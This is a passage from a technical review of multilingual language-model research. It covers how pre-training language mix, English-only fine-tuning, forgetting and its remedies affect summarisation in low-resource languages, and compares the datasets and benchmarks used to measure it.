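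*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) expanded the training mix from 12 languages to 200. It compared ordinary networks with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks (experts) and send each token through only one. This adds capacity with little extra computation per token.

The table shows their results alongside those of Chang and colleagues. All the comparisons hold the amount of text in the tested languages fixed, but the studies use different formulas to calculate the loss figures, so these are comparable only within a study.

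| Study | Parameters | Languages | Tested in | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 45 million | 1 to 11 | Languages with 1 billion tokens | Like losing 63% of the text |
| Foroutan and colleagues, natural proportions | 3 billion | 25 to 400, plus English | English | Loss unchanged at 2.678 |
| Foroutan and colleagues, small languages boosted | 3 billion | 25 to 400, plus English | English | Loss up from 2.675 to 2.707 |
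| Dag and colleagues, ordinary network | 93 to 590 million | 12 to 200 | The original 12 | Loss up by 0.080 |
| Dag and colleagues, 32 experts | 93 to 590 million in use per token | 12 to 200 | The original 12 | Loss up by 0.014 |

These results conflict less than they seem to. When languages appear in their natural proportions, the 300th or 400th supplies so little text that it can hardly interfere with English, so the unchanged loss is weak evidence that adding languages does no harm. When the smaller languages received a substantial share of the training, English loss rose slightly. ATLAS would also predict a slight rise for a fairly large model, because the size term shrinks as parameters increase.

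Foroutan and colleagues blame the rise on the poor quality of text in small languages. But increasing those languages' share of the training data adds both noisy text and competition between languages for the model's parameters, and their experiment doesn't separate the two. Data quality can matter: DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, reports in *ÜberWeb* that better English text improved accuracy in 12 of 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average.

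The evidence for limited capacity is stronger. Using 32 experts instead of one network removed 83% of the penalty that Dag and colleagues measured. The reduction was between 66% and 84% in three repeats at one model size. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in models that read text as images and so have no token vocabulary to divide among languages. With the text per language held fixed, adding languages lowered scores on all five benchmarks, and using a larger model more than made up for the losses. A shortage of vocabulary therefore can't be the only cause.

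*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so the curse isn't mathematically inevitable. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would require no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. The paper still found a curse in trained models, so current training methods fall short of what is possible.

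Averages can also hide harm to particular languages. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200, they needed 1.92 times the computation to restore the average loss in the original 50. At that point, 32 of the 50 still had higher loss than before. A model that restored all 50 used 2.32 times the computation.

### How much English to mix in

English text can replace text in other languages or be added to it, and the effects differ. Foroutan and colleagues tested both cases with 30 languages. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss in other languages stayed fairly stable until English made up about 40% of the mix, then rose. When they fixed the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English, the English did no visible harm even at 60% of the mix.

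The experiments also tested whether a related language would help more than English. For Slavic languages and others written in Cyrillic, English and Russian worked about equally well when either made up no more than half of the training text. Russian was slightly better at 60% or more, when little text was left for the other languages. Combining English and Russian gave the lowest loss.

When a language has very little text, the best training mix can be almost entirely English. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) found the best mix to be 97.5% English and 2.5% target language. Once a model has trained on all the available target-language text, the alternative to adding English is repeating that text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that models tolerate far more repetition of scarce text when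 it is mixed with other text. English can therefore help a low-resource language even if the transfer score from English to that language is zero or negative, because the score compares English with new text in the target language.

*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) supports this conclusion with about 1,000 models trained on English and Arabic. Adding English data improved Arabic results more than searching for better training settings did. The evidence comes from one language pair and one test of science questions, with a single run per setting.

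Developers of open models have used similar experiments to choose their training mixes, but these experiments do not always show how much English is best. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes trials for Soofi S, a German–English model, in which every candidate mix was 90% to 93% English. The trials could identify the best German sources, but the share of English varied too little to show whether the model needed so much of it.

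*In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) reports on a much more balanced mix. Its developers continued training an existing model on 120 billion tokens, 55% English and 45% Indian languages. Accuracy on MILU, a test of knowledge in Indian languages and English, changed as follows:

| Language | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.6 | 63.9 | −1.7 |
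| Hindi | 53.1 | 51.4 | −1.8 |
| Bengali | 39.4 | 47.7 | +8.4 |
| Tamil | 34.2 | 46.6 | +12.4 |
| Kannada | 32.8 | 47.2 | +14.4 |

The languages that started lowest gained most, while English and Hindi got slightly worse. A model with weak Kannada or Bengali can therefore improve a great deal in those languages without starting from scratch. The experiment compares one model before and after training, so it doesn't show how another training mix would have done.

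### Foreign text in English corpora

Even models that developers describe as English-only are trained on some text in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language detector over the training corpora of several such models, including T5 and RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in missing words on the same text as BART. The detector classed between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in each corpus as non-English. These made up only 0.78% of RoBERTa's training text and 0.22% of T5's. Automatic filters make mistakes, and even a tiny error rate lets a lot of non-English text into corpora this large.

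The detector also flagged some English lines by mistake. Blevins and Zettlemoyer checked 200 flagged lines from each corpus by hand. Most were entirely in another language, but in a collection of stories, 55 of the 200 were in English, often short lines of dialogue.

They then tested the models in about 50 languages on part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on). For the larger RoBERTa model, accuracy in a language correlated at 0.67 with the amount of that language in the training text, but only at about 0.30 with the language's grammatical similarity to English. After fine-tuning on tagging, the smaller RoBERTa model averaged just 2.65 points below a comparable multilingual model.

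T5 benefited less consistently from its foreign text (a correlation of 0.13), probably because its tokeniser turns much non-Latin text into "unknown" tokens. In German and Portuguese, which use the Latin alphabet, T5 tagged words better than multilingual BERT, another model trained to fill in missing words.

The correlations suggest that these models learned something about other languages from stray text, but they don't prove it. Nobody in the study retrained a model on cleaned English text to see whether the ability disappeared. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) provides evidence of another mechanism, reporting that models trained separately on different languages had partly matching internal representations. An audit of the English, French and Russian corpora found at most 0.1% of lines in another language, too little to explain the match, but about 1.5% of lines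 in the Swahili corpus were in English.

Neither mechanism would give an English-centric model much ability to write in a low-resource language. The largest language after English made up 0.15% of RoBERTa's training text and 0.05% of T5's, and most languages had far less. To write a summary, a model must choose words and form grammatical sentences, not just recognise words as it does in tagging.

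### From prediction loss to summaries

Some of these experiments measure prediction loss and others measure accuracy on tasks such as answering questions or tagging words, but none measures summary quality. Loss is an average over all tokens, many of them easy to predict, so a few wrong tokens barely change it. Those few tokens can make a summary useless, for example by naming the wrong person as the winner of an election. A model can also predict the next word of a human-written text fairly well and still drift into English when it writes several sentences of its own.

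In these studies, loss and task performance did not always change together. When Foroutan and colleagues raised the share of English above half of a fixed amount of training data, loss in the other languages got worse but their benchmark scores did not. Dag and colleagues found that extra experts reduced the increase in loss from adding languages, but the effect on accuracy depended on the task. With 200 languages instead of 12, the gain from extra experts was larger on a grammar test and smaller on two tests of choosing the right ending to a passage.

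Only one experiment in this section involves rewriting text. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied lexical normalisation, which replaces informal spellings with standard ones, such as "u" with "you". On average, a model of fixed size did best with two or three languages. With twelve, its performance fell by about 40%, or 52% when the total amount of training text was capped. These figures can't be applied to summaries, because summarising an article is very different from correcting single words.

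## Controlled fine-tuning experiments: models taught to summarise in English and tested in other languages

In these experiments, researchers fine-tune a multilingual model only on English articles and their summaries, then score the summaries it produces for articles in another language, such as Thai. The test is zero-shot because the model was pre-trained on Thai text but never trained to summarise it. This matches the situation of a developer who has many article-summary pairs in English but none in Thai.

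For comparison, the researchers fine-tune another copy of the model on pairs that include some in Thai. Both copies had the same pre-training, so the difference between their Thai summaries comes from the fine-tuning data and can't be used to measure harm from English-centric pre-training. The main models in these experiments, mT5 and mBART-50, were pre-trained on many languages, whereas a model pre-trained on English alone would have had little ability in Thai to lose during fine-tuning.

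### WikiLingua-0

Later work builds on the experiment by Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*. They started from WikiLingua, a collection of how-to guides in 18 languages, where the step headings serve as the summary. They kept only the English training pairs and called the result WikiLingua-0. The 17 test languages include Thai, Hindi and Turkish, but not Bengali, Swahili or Yoruba.

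Ordinary ROUGE uses spaces to find words, but Thai, Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. Vu and colleagues therefore counted shared tokens instead and called the score SP-ROUGE. Across eight languages, its average correlation with human judgements was 0.68 for precision and 0.65 for recall. Scores are comparable only within a language, because a tokeniser cuts some languages into smaller pieces than others.

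They trained five sizes of mT5, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and learns only a short series of vectors, usually 100, which go in front of the article as if they were extra tokens. The largest model scored as follows:

| Method | English | French | Russian | Vietnamese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
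| Copying the first 64 tokens | 20.7 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 22.1 | 15.9 |
| Full fine-tuning on English pairs | 46.7 | 35.5 | 27.2 | 34.0 | 30.1 |
| Prompt tuning on English pairs | 43.4 | 37.4 | 29.2 | 38.0 | 37.4 |
| Full fine-tuning on pairs in all 18 languages | 47.1 | 44.9 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 50.2 |

Prompt tuning was worse than full fine-tuning in English but better in the other four languages, most of all in Thai (37.4 against 30.1). Its scores were still lower than those from training on all the languages, by 5.8 points in Vietnamese and 12.8 in Thai. So mT5 had learned enough Thai in pre-training to write much better summaries than it did after fine-tuning on only English examples.

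Prompt tuning scored higher in 11 of the 17 languages, but much lower in Chinese (31.9 against 40.8) and Hindi (17.9 against 23.1). The prompt-tuned models also had an advantage, because Vu and colleagues first trained them for another 100,000 steps on unlabelled text in many languages. For each language, they reported the saved version of a model that did best on 250 labelled examples. A developer without such examples would probably get slightly worse results.

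### How English examples suppress other languages

Many of the summaries were partly or wholly in English. For Russian articles, a language detector measured the confidence with which each summary could be identified as Russian. After full fine-tuning, the average was 0.0% for the smallest model and 57.5% for the largest. With prompt tuning, the averages were 10.1% and 84.4%. These scores only approximate the share of Russian text.

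Vu and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability when a network trains on something new. After pre-training, mT5 can restore missing Russian words in a Russian text. Fine-tuning on each English example then adjusts the model's parameters to make the next English word of the summary more probable, which makes every other token, including the Russian ones, less probable at that point. No training example has a Russian summary, so nothing corrects the change. The same examples that teach the model to pick out the main points also teach it to write summaries in English.

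Both habits carry over when the model receives a Russian article. mT5 has no marker for the output language, so only the article indicates that the summary should be in Russian. Once the model has written an English word, it is even more likely to continue in English. By the first saved version, after 5,000 of 100,000 training steps, over 60% of the characters the largest model wrote for Russian and Thai articles were already basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation.

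Vu and colleagues also varied how much of the largest model they trained:

| What they trained | English score | Thai score | Output in Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vector | 37.8 | 36.4 | 99.3% |
| 10 vectors | 41.2 | 41.2 | 91.3% |
| 100 vectors | 43.4 | 37.4 | 75.5% |
| 1,000 vectors | 40.8 | 37.8 | 81.7% |
| All parameters | 46.7 | 30.1 | 16.8% |

A prompt of one vector can't store much about summarising, but it also keeps the model close to its pre-training. With more trainable numbers, the model fits the English examples more closely, and all of those examples have English summaries. Ten vectors gave the best Thai score, 3.8 points above the standard 100 vectors. The prompt of 1,000 vectors doesn't fit this pattern, though it also did worse in English and its English scores varied more between runs. All four prompts started from the same further-trained model, so the further training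 can't explain the differences between them.

Increasing the total size of the model had the opposite effect. Larger models wrote more of their output in the right language, whichever method Vu and colleagues used.

Two of the researchers, native speakers of Hindi and Vietnamese, read 50 of the largest model's summaries from each method. Full fine-tuning often produced sentences that switched between languages. One Hindi summary began with the English words "Go to a", then the Hindi word for "dentist". The mixed summaries generally made sense to a bilingual reader. The Vietnamese ones were about as good as those from prompt tuning once the reader mentally translated the English words, which someone who reads only Vietnamese could not do. The fully fine-tuned model could therefore still find the main points of a Vietnamese guide, and much of its lower score came from English words that match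 nothing in a Vietnamese reference.

In *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, Li and Murray (2023) measured the cosine similarity between mT5's vectors for sentences and their translations. As they fine-tuned the model on English summaries, the vectors for a sentence and its translation became more similar.

Similar vectors across languages help with classification. If "I am happy" and "Je suis content" have almost the same vector, a model that has learned to label the English sentence as positive will label the French one as positive too. But summaries in different languages need different words. In a sample of five WikiLingua languages, only 0.13% of the correct outputs were the same across languages, mainly numbers and names. If the vectors were identical, the part of the network that generates the summary would have no information about which language the article was in.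 In Li and Murray's three text-generation tasks, greater similarity was associated with lower scores.

Adding labelled pairs in a second language reduced wrong-language output by 68% and raised ROUGE-L by 1.5 points on average. Li and Murray argue that the second language stops the vectors from becoming too similar. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the training data now includes summaries that aren't in English.

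### Repairs: unlabelled text, split prompts and translation

Vu and colleagues tried several ways of closing the gap. The table shows how many points each added to full fine-tuning on English pairs, again for the largest model:

| Change | French | Russian | Vietnamese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in 1% unlabelled text in the target language | +4.0 | +5.1 | +4.3 | +2.3 |
| Translate test articles into English and summaries back | +3.4 | +5.7 | +5.2 | +1.6 |
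| Translate the English training pairs | +6.1 | +7.7 | +7.4 | +8.6 |
| Use labelled pairs in all 18 languages | +9.4 | +10.4 | +9.8 | +20.1 |

With unlabelled text mixed into the fine-tuning data, one training example in a hundred has the model restore missing pieces of, say, a Russian text, exactly as in pre-training, so producing English there now counts as an error. For the model with 580 million parameters, this raised the Russian share of the output from 0.7% to 73.5% and the score from 15.3 to 24.1. In early trials, 1% unlabelled text worked better than any larger share, perhaps because more of it distracts from summarising. At the largest model size, mixing did not consistently improve prompt tuning.

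Factorised prompts are meant to separate the language from the task. Vu and colleagues split the 100 vectors into a language half and a task half, and trained both on seven exercises with unlabelled text in each of the 18 languages. They then froze the English half and trained a new task half on English summaries. To summarise a Russian article, they replaced the English half with the Russian one. In the model with 580 million parameters, the Russian score rose from 14.3 to 17.8. About half of that gain appeared without the swap, so that part came from the extra training. In the largest model, factorised prompts didn't help.

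Translating the training pairs worked best of the repairs in the table. It recovered 65% to 76% of the missing points in French, Russian and Vietnamese, but only 43% in Thai. Vu and colleagues blame machine translation, which is still poor in some languages. Translation is therefore likely to help least in languages with little text, where developers are also least likely to have labelled pairs.

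### Separate modules and smaller training steps

Later work has largely solved the problem of wrong-language output in multilingual models. *mmT5* (Pfeiffer, Piccinno and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model that shares most of its parameters among 100 languages but, from the start of pre-training, gives each language its own small module in every layer. In the version with 580 million shared parameters, the modules for one language add 14 million. The modules stay frozen during fine-tuning, and at test time the developer switches to those for the article's language.

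Pfeiffer and colleagues fine-tuned mmT5 on the Arabic, English, Japanese and Chinese article-summary pairs in XL-Sum, a collection of BBC news articles with summaries in over 40 languages. In the languages left out of fine-tuning, mmT5 wrote 99% of its summaries in the right language, against 7% for an equally large model without separate modules for each language. To reach 99%, they had to freeze part of the decoder, which writes the output, as well as the modules. When they let all the shared parameters change, the figure was only 1%, because those parameters drifted away from the frozen modules.

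The modules improved quality more when the labelled pairs came from four languages, raising ROUGE-2 from 6.0 to 16.1. With English pairs alone, they raised it from 2.8 to 6.1. The 99% figure comes from the four-language test, so it doesn't show that modules solve the problem for a developer who has only English pairs.

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks*, found that a much simpler remedy for output in the wrong language was to lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. At higher rates, mT5 and mBART learned the English task well but answered in English whatever the language of the article. At lower rates, they still learned the task and wrote almost entirely in the right language, though they usually scored slightly lower in English.

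Chirkova and Nikoulina tested summaries in Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. The table shows mT5's average ROUGE-2 after full fine-tuning at a suitable rate, with the right language in at least 99.6% of outputs in every case:

| Training pairs | 580 million parameters | 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| English, Japanese and Arabic | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| English pairs translated into the test languages | 8.5 | 10.8 |

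Models fine-tuned on English pairs alone scored within a point of those fine-tuned on translated data, and models fine-tuned on pairs in three languages scored slightly higher than those using translation. Mixing in unlabelled text, which had greatly improved results for Vu and colleagues, often lowered scores here, probably because models trained at a low learning rate already produce little output in the wrong language, the problem that unlabelled text helps prevent.

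Fine-tuning on English therefore doesn't inevitably make a multilingual model answer in English, and some of the forgetting reported in 2022 may have come from training steps that were too large. How much is unknown, because Chirkova and Nikoulina couldn't find the learning rates that Vu and colleagues or Pfeiffer and colleagues had used. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, since Li and Murray had trained the same size of mT5 on different data at a slightly lower rate than the one that worked here, and still got wrong-language output.

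A model that performs as well as one trained on translated data may still do worse than one trained on real summaries. In Vu and colleagues' experiment, models trained on translated pairs scored 2.4 to 11.5 points below those trained on labelled pairs in all the languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina didn't make that comparison, and all five of their test languages have plenty of pre-training text.

A summary in the right language can still be inaccurate. For a French article about a Tanzanian professor who had won an African Union science prize, one version of mBART wrote fluent French but attributed the prize to the World Bank.

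### How many examples undo the forgetting

"Forgetting" suggests that the model has lost its knowledge of other languages. Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2024), in *SUMTRA*, tested whether it comes back. Their task was to read an English news article and write the summary in another language. They compared two versions of mBART-50, one of which had first learned to write English summaries of English articles. They then fine-tuned both on increasing numbers of examples of the real task and measured BERTScore:

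| Examples of the task | Spanish, no English stage | Spanish, English stage first | Bengali, no English stage | Bengali, English stage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 30.0 | 25.8 | 16.3 |
| 100 | 26.5 | 30.8 | 39.7 | 16.4 |
| 1,000 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 60.5 | 62.6 |

Fine-tuning on English clearly harmed mBART-50's Bengali summaries at first, but 1,000 Bengali examples more than reversed the harm. That is far too few to teach a model Bengali from nothing, so English fine-tuning must have suppressed the Bengali that mBART-50 learned in pre-training without erasing most of it. Parnell and colleagues put the point of recovery at around 100 examples, but in these Bengali results it falls between 100 and 1,000.

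The English stage did not reliably help after recovery. With 1,000 examples, the version that had gone through it averaged 55.7 over six languages, against 56.4 for the version that hadn't. On WikiLingua, the version with the English stage scored higher, at 59.4 against 58.6.

Parnell and colleagues' own system, SumTra, avoids forgetting by using one model to summarise the article in English and another to translate the summary. The first model passes the second its probabilities for each word instead of a final choice, so developers can train the two together. With no examples of the task, SumTra averaged 56.3, about the same as mBART-50 with 1,000 examples. Its ROUGE scores were lowest in Bengali, where mBART-50 overtook it at about 500 examples. SumTra also requires an English article, so a Bengali one would need translating first.

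### From an English-only summariser to Slovene

Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja (2020), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Abstractive Summarizer to Less-resource Language*, began with a summariser trained only in English, on about 287,000 article-summary pairs from CNN/DailyMail. They replaced its English word vectors with Slovene ones, rotated so that Slovene words lay close to English words with similar meanings. The system could then process Slovene text, but it combined Slovene words using English grammar.

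They went on to train it with increasing numbers of news articles from the Slovenian Press Agency, using each article's first paragraph as the summary:

| Slovene pairs | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.74 | 16.27 |
| 1,176 | 1.96 | 11.61 |
| 11,756 | 3.71 | 13.87 |
| 29,391 | 5.00 | 17.12 |
| 58,782 | 6.09 | 18.91 |
| 117,563 | 6.81 | 19.16 |
| 117,563, without the English training | 6.62 | 18.64 |

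The score with no Slovene pairs overstates the quality of the summaries. They ran to about 500 characters, more than twice as long as those after 1,176 pairs, so they matched more of the reference despite being hard to read. With all the Slovene pairs, starting from the English summariser added just 0.2 points of ROUGE-2 and 0.5 of ROUGE-L. Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that English training might matter more when Slovene pairs are scarce, but they trained no Slovene-only model on the smaller sets, so their results can't confirm it.

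An improved version of the system then generated 64 candidates for each sentence and kept the best. Eight people rated its summaries of ten articles, giving them 3.4 out of 5 for readability, against 4.2 for the journalists' paragraphs. Its accuracy rating was slightly higher than the journalists' (3.1 against 2.9), partly because opening paragraphs often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The system still made plain errors, such as placing a play's premiere in Ljubljana instead of Maribor.

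This experiment comes closer than the others to testing a model trained in a different language from the one it is tested in. But the model was trained on English summaries, not pre-trained on large amounts of unlabelled English, and its word vectors came from Slovene text.

### Language-neutral sentence vectors

Li and Murray found that similar vectors for different languages cause problems when one model has to write in all of them. The similarity is useful if the model writes in only one language. *Using Multimodal and Language-Agnostic Sentence Embeddings for Abstractive Summarization* (Chellaf, Mdhaffar and colleagues, 2026) describes a summariser built on this principle. An existing multilingual model turns each sentence of the article into a single vector that is roughly the same in any language. BARThez, a version of BART pre-trained on French, then turns the series of vectors into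 a summary. It was trained only on French articles and summaries, and it always writes in French.

Chellaf and colleagues tested the method on news in 14 low-resource languages. It had the highest BERTScore in 12 of them, beating both a system that translated the article into French before summarising it and a prompted Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For Yoruba, it scored 30.8, against 16.3 for the translation system and 24.0 for Llama. It also worked for Igbo and Kirundi, although the model that makes the vectors had not been trained on either language. But the test sets were small, with 33 articles in Yoruba and 20 in Igbo.

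A single vector for a whole sentence captures the gist well but often loses names. On French news, 59% of the names in the system's summaries didn't occur in the article, compared with 27% for ordinary BARThez. The measure is strict, since 34% of the names in the human-written summaries didn't occur there either. Giving the system a list of names from the article lowered its figure to 34%. Chellaf and colleagues couldn't do this for the low-resource languages because they lacked accurate programs for finding names in them. The Yoruba summaries may therefore contain many wrong names, which BERTScore doesn't check for.

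The system helps French speakers follow Yoruba news, but it doesn't serve Yoruba speakers. To produce summaries in Yoruba, the same design would need a model that writes Yoruba as well as BARThez writes French, and there is far less Yoruba text than French text to train one on.

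## Benchmarks of fine-tuned summarisers: English, multilingual and single-language models compared

To find out whether pre-training on a single language is a handicap, researchers need to test differently pre-trained models on the same set of articles in one language. Until about 2020, nearly all large collections of article-summary pairs were in English.

### Building multilingual datasets

Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021), in *XL-Sum*, took advantage of a habit of BBC journalists, who usually open an article with a bold paragraph of one or two sentences that gives the main story. They used this paragraph as the summary and the rest of the article, without its headline, as the text to summarise. Their program crawled the BBC's sites and kept an article only if it met three conditions:

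- The bold paragraph was one of the first two.
- At least 95% of that paragraph was bold or hyperlinked.
- The remaining text was at least twice as long as the summary.

The BBC publishes in 43 languages, and XL-Sum counts Serbian twice because it appears in two scripts. Of its roughly one million pairs, 301,444 are in English, 10,005 in Swahili, 8,226 in Bengali, 6,316 in Yoruba and 1,101 in Scottish Gaelic.

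Hasan and colleagues hired evaluators to read about 250 article-summary pairs in each of the ten most widely spoken languages. The share of summaries that conveyed what the article was about ranged from 85% in Spanish to nearly 100% in English, and almost none contradicted the article. But about a third contained something that a reader couldn't infer from the article, usually a small addition such as a job title or a spelled-out acronym. One summary mentioned "President-elect Joe Biden" although "Joe" appeared nowhere in the article. The ten languages included Bengali but not Yoruba, Amharic or Scottish Gaelic, so the evaluators didn't check summaries in those three.

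The additions affect scores because a model can earn ROUGE points for "Joe" only if it learned the name somewhere else. The test therefore partly measures outside knowledge. It also rewards summarisers for adding facts that the article doesn't contain, which is risky.

Other collections use different sources. *MLSUM* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) uses one newspaper or news site per language, such as Le Monde for French. *WikiLingua* (2020) introduced the how-to guides that Vu and colleagues later used. MassiveSumm gathers articles from a wide range of news sites, and LR-Sum uses Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. Palen-Michel and Lignos, who built LR-Sum, later tested several methods in *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025). *PMIndiaSum* (Urlana, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pairs articles from the Indian prime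 minister's website with their headlines.

| Dataset | Languages | Source | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL-Sum | 44 | BBC | English has 274 times as many pairs as Scottish Gaelic |
| MLSUM | 5 | One news outlet per language | Russian has about a tenth as many pairs as the others, or fewer |
| WikiLingua | 18 | How-to guides | Shared illustrations link a guide to its translations |
| MassiveSumm | 92 | Many news sites | Users get links and scripts, not the texts |
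| LR-Sum | 40 | Voice of America | Many of the languages are low-resource |
| PMIndiaSum | 14 | Indian prime minister's website | 232 articles exist in all 14 languages |

Urlana and colleagues chose headlines as summaries because the first sentence of an article is often a poor one. Native speakers judged both for 50 articles each in English, Hindi and Telugu. They accepted 47 to 49 of the headlines in each language, but only 28 of the first sentences in English, 35 in Telugu and 45 in Hindi. This is less of a problem for XL-Sum, since BBC journalists write the bold paragraph to sum up the story.

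### Why scores in two languages can't be subtracted

After fine-tuning on all of XL-Sum, mT5 had a ROUGE-2 of 15.18 in English and 11.43 in Bengali. The difference of 3.75 points cannot be attributed to language alone, because the English and Bengali tests use different articles and reference summaries, which can change a score by far more than that.

Scialom and colleagues measured how much they matter. The table shows ROUGE-L for three methods on MLSUM and, for English, CNN/DailyMail:

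| Method | English | German | Turkish | French | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first three sentences | 35.2 | 33.1 | 28.9 | 19.7 | 13.7 | 5.9 |
| Copy the best-matching sentences | 53.6 | 52.3 | 45.8 | 37.7 | 35.8 | 29.8 |
| Fine-tuned multilingual BERT | 35.4 | 42.0 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 20.4 | 9.5 |

Scores in different languages don't reliably show how well a model summarises each one. Copying an article's first three sentences requires no knowledge of any language, yet it scored 29 points lower in Russian than in English. The Russian reference summaries are much shorter (15 words on average against 56), and 31% of their words don't appear in the article, compared with 9% in English. Multilingual BERT scored higher in German than in English, but that doesn't necessarily mean it summarises German better.

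The way a program splits text into words also affects ROUGE scores. XL-Sum's highest reported ROUGE-2, 23.34, was in Japanese, and Hasan and colleagues suspect that their program cut Japanese into unusually small pieces. Even within a language, two scores may not be comparable. In *mLongT5* (2023), a version of mT5 for longer texts scored lower than mT5 in Amharic, Arabic, Azerbaijani and Bengali, but almost three times as high in Burmese (a ROUGE-1 of 45.28 against 15.96). A difference in how the two evaluations split Burmese words is a more likely explanation than better summaries.

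Using translations of the same articles removes some of these differences but not all. PMIndiaSum has the same 116 test articles in every language, and copying the first sentence still gave a ROUGE-2 of 44.8 in Hindi and 23.8 in Malayalam. Malayalam packs more into each word, and its headlines average 10 words, compared with 15 in Hindi, so a single different suffix removes a larger share of the matches. A fair comparison of models keeps the language, the articles and the scoring method the same.

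### One model for all languages, or one for each

Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 in two ways. They trained one model jointly on all the languages, drawing low-resource languages more often than their share of the pairs, and separate models on five languages alone. ROUGE-2 was higher with joint training in all five:

| Language | Separate model | Joint model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 5.12 | 6.34 | +1.22 |
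| Azerbaijani | 6.94 | 8.20 | +1.26 |
| Bengali | 9.50 | 11.43 | +1.93 |
| Japanese | 21.35 | 23.34 | +1.99 |
| Swahili | 15.97 | 18.16 | +2.19 |

The XL-Sum paper attributes the multilingual model's gain over single-language models to transfer between similar languages. That can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese has no close relative in XL-Sum and gained more than Bengali, which has several. The multilingual model may have learned more about summarising because it trained on a million pairs rather than a few thousand. It also trained with more computing power and larger batches, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with other languages.

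Joint training doesn't always help. Scialom and colleagues saw no significant difference on MLSUM, where most languages have over 200,000 article-summary pairs. On PMIndiaSum, joint training lowered scores when the article and summary were in the same language. Versions of mBART-50 fine-tuned on a single language beat the joint one by 0.4 to 5.8 points of ROUGE-2, depending on the language. For IndicBART, a smaller model pre-trained on Indian languages, the advantage was 3.0 to 15.4 points in every language except Manipuri, where the joint model was slightly ahead.

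But the joint models in PMIndiaSum also had to learn to summarise across languages, for example by writing a Tamil headline for a Hindi article. Only 10 of the 100 combinations that the joint mBART-50 learned kept to one language. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unifying Multi-Lingual and Cross-Lingual Summarization*, separated the two effects by training mBART-50 on WikiLingua in three ways. The table gives ROUGE-2 for summaries in the language of the article:

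| Training | English | French | Hindi | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 17.5 | 17.4 | 11.5 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Joint, same-language pairs only | 17.9 | 18.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 | 22.3 |
| Joint, with cross-language pairs added | 18.2 | 17.9 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 |

Training jointly on same-language pairs raised scores in all five languages. Adding cross-language pairs lowered four of the five scores, but none fell below the separate model's score. The cross-language pairs therefore probably explain part of the loss in PMIndiaSum, where they made up more of the training. But there is no evidence in Wang and colleagues' results that they could explain a loss of 15 points.

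Human evaluation of mBART-50 also gave different results from ROUGE. Urlana and colleagues had annotators look for errors in 50 summaries from each model. In Telugu, the annotators found no errors in 31 of the joint model's summaries and 25 of the separate model's. In Hindi, the counts were 24 and 20, and in English they were about equal. The samples are small, but they give little reason to think that joint training made mBART-50's summaries worse for readers.

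### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning can also change fewer of a model's parameters. Low-rank adaptation leaves each large table of parameters, W₀, as it was after pre-training and learns a correction to add to it:

W = W₀ + B × A

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. When d and k are both 1,000 and r is 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

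Whitehouse, Huot and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Multilingual Summarization*, tested this on XL-Sum with two sizes of PaLM 2, a multilingual model from Google. The table shows average ROUGE-L, counted over tokens instead of words:

| Model | Training pairs | Tested in | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | All languages | All languages | 31.11 | 29.03 |
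| Smaller | English only | Other languages | 5.20 | 21.13 |
| Larger | All languages | All languages | 36.99 | 36.29 |
| Larger | English only | Other languages | 33.22 | 33.31 |

The second row shows the forgetting that Vu and colleagues described. The smaller model wrote mostly in English after full fine-tuning, and low-rank adaptation prevented much of this forgetting. The larger model scored well with either method. Wrong-language output after English fine-tuning is therefore mainly a problem for smaller models, at least within this family.

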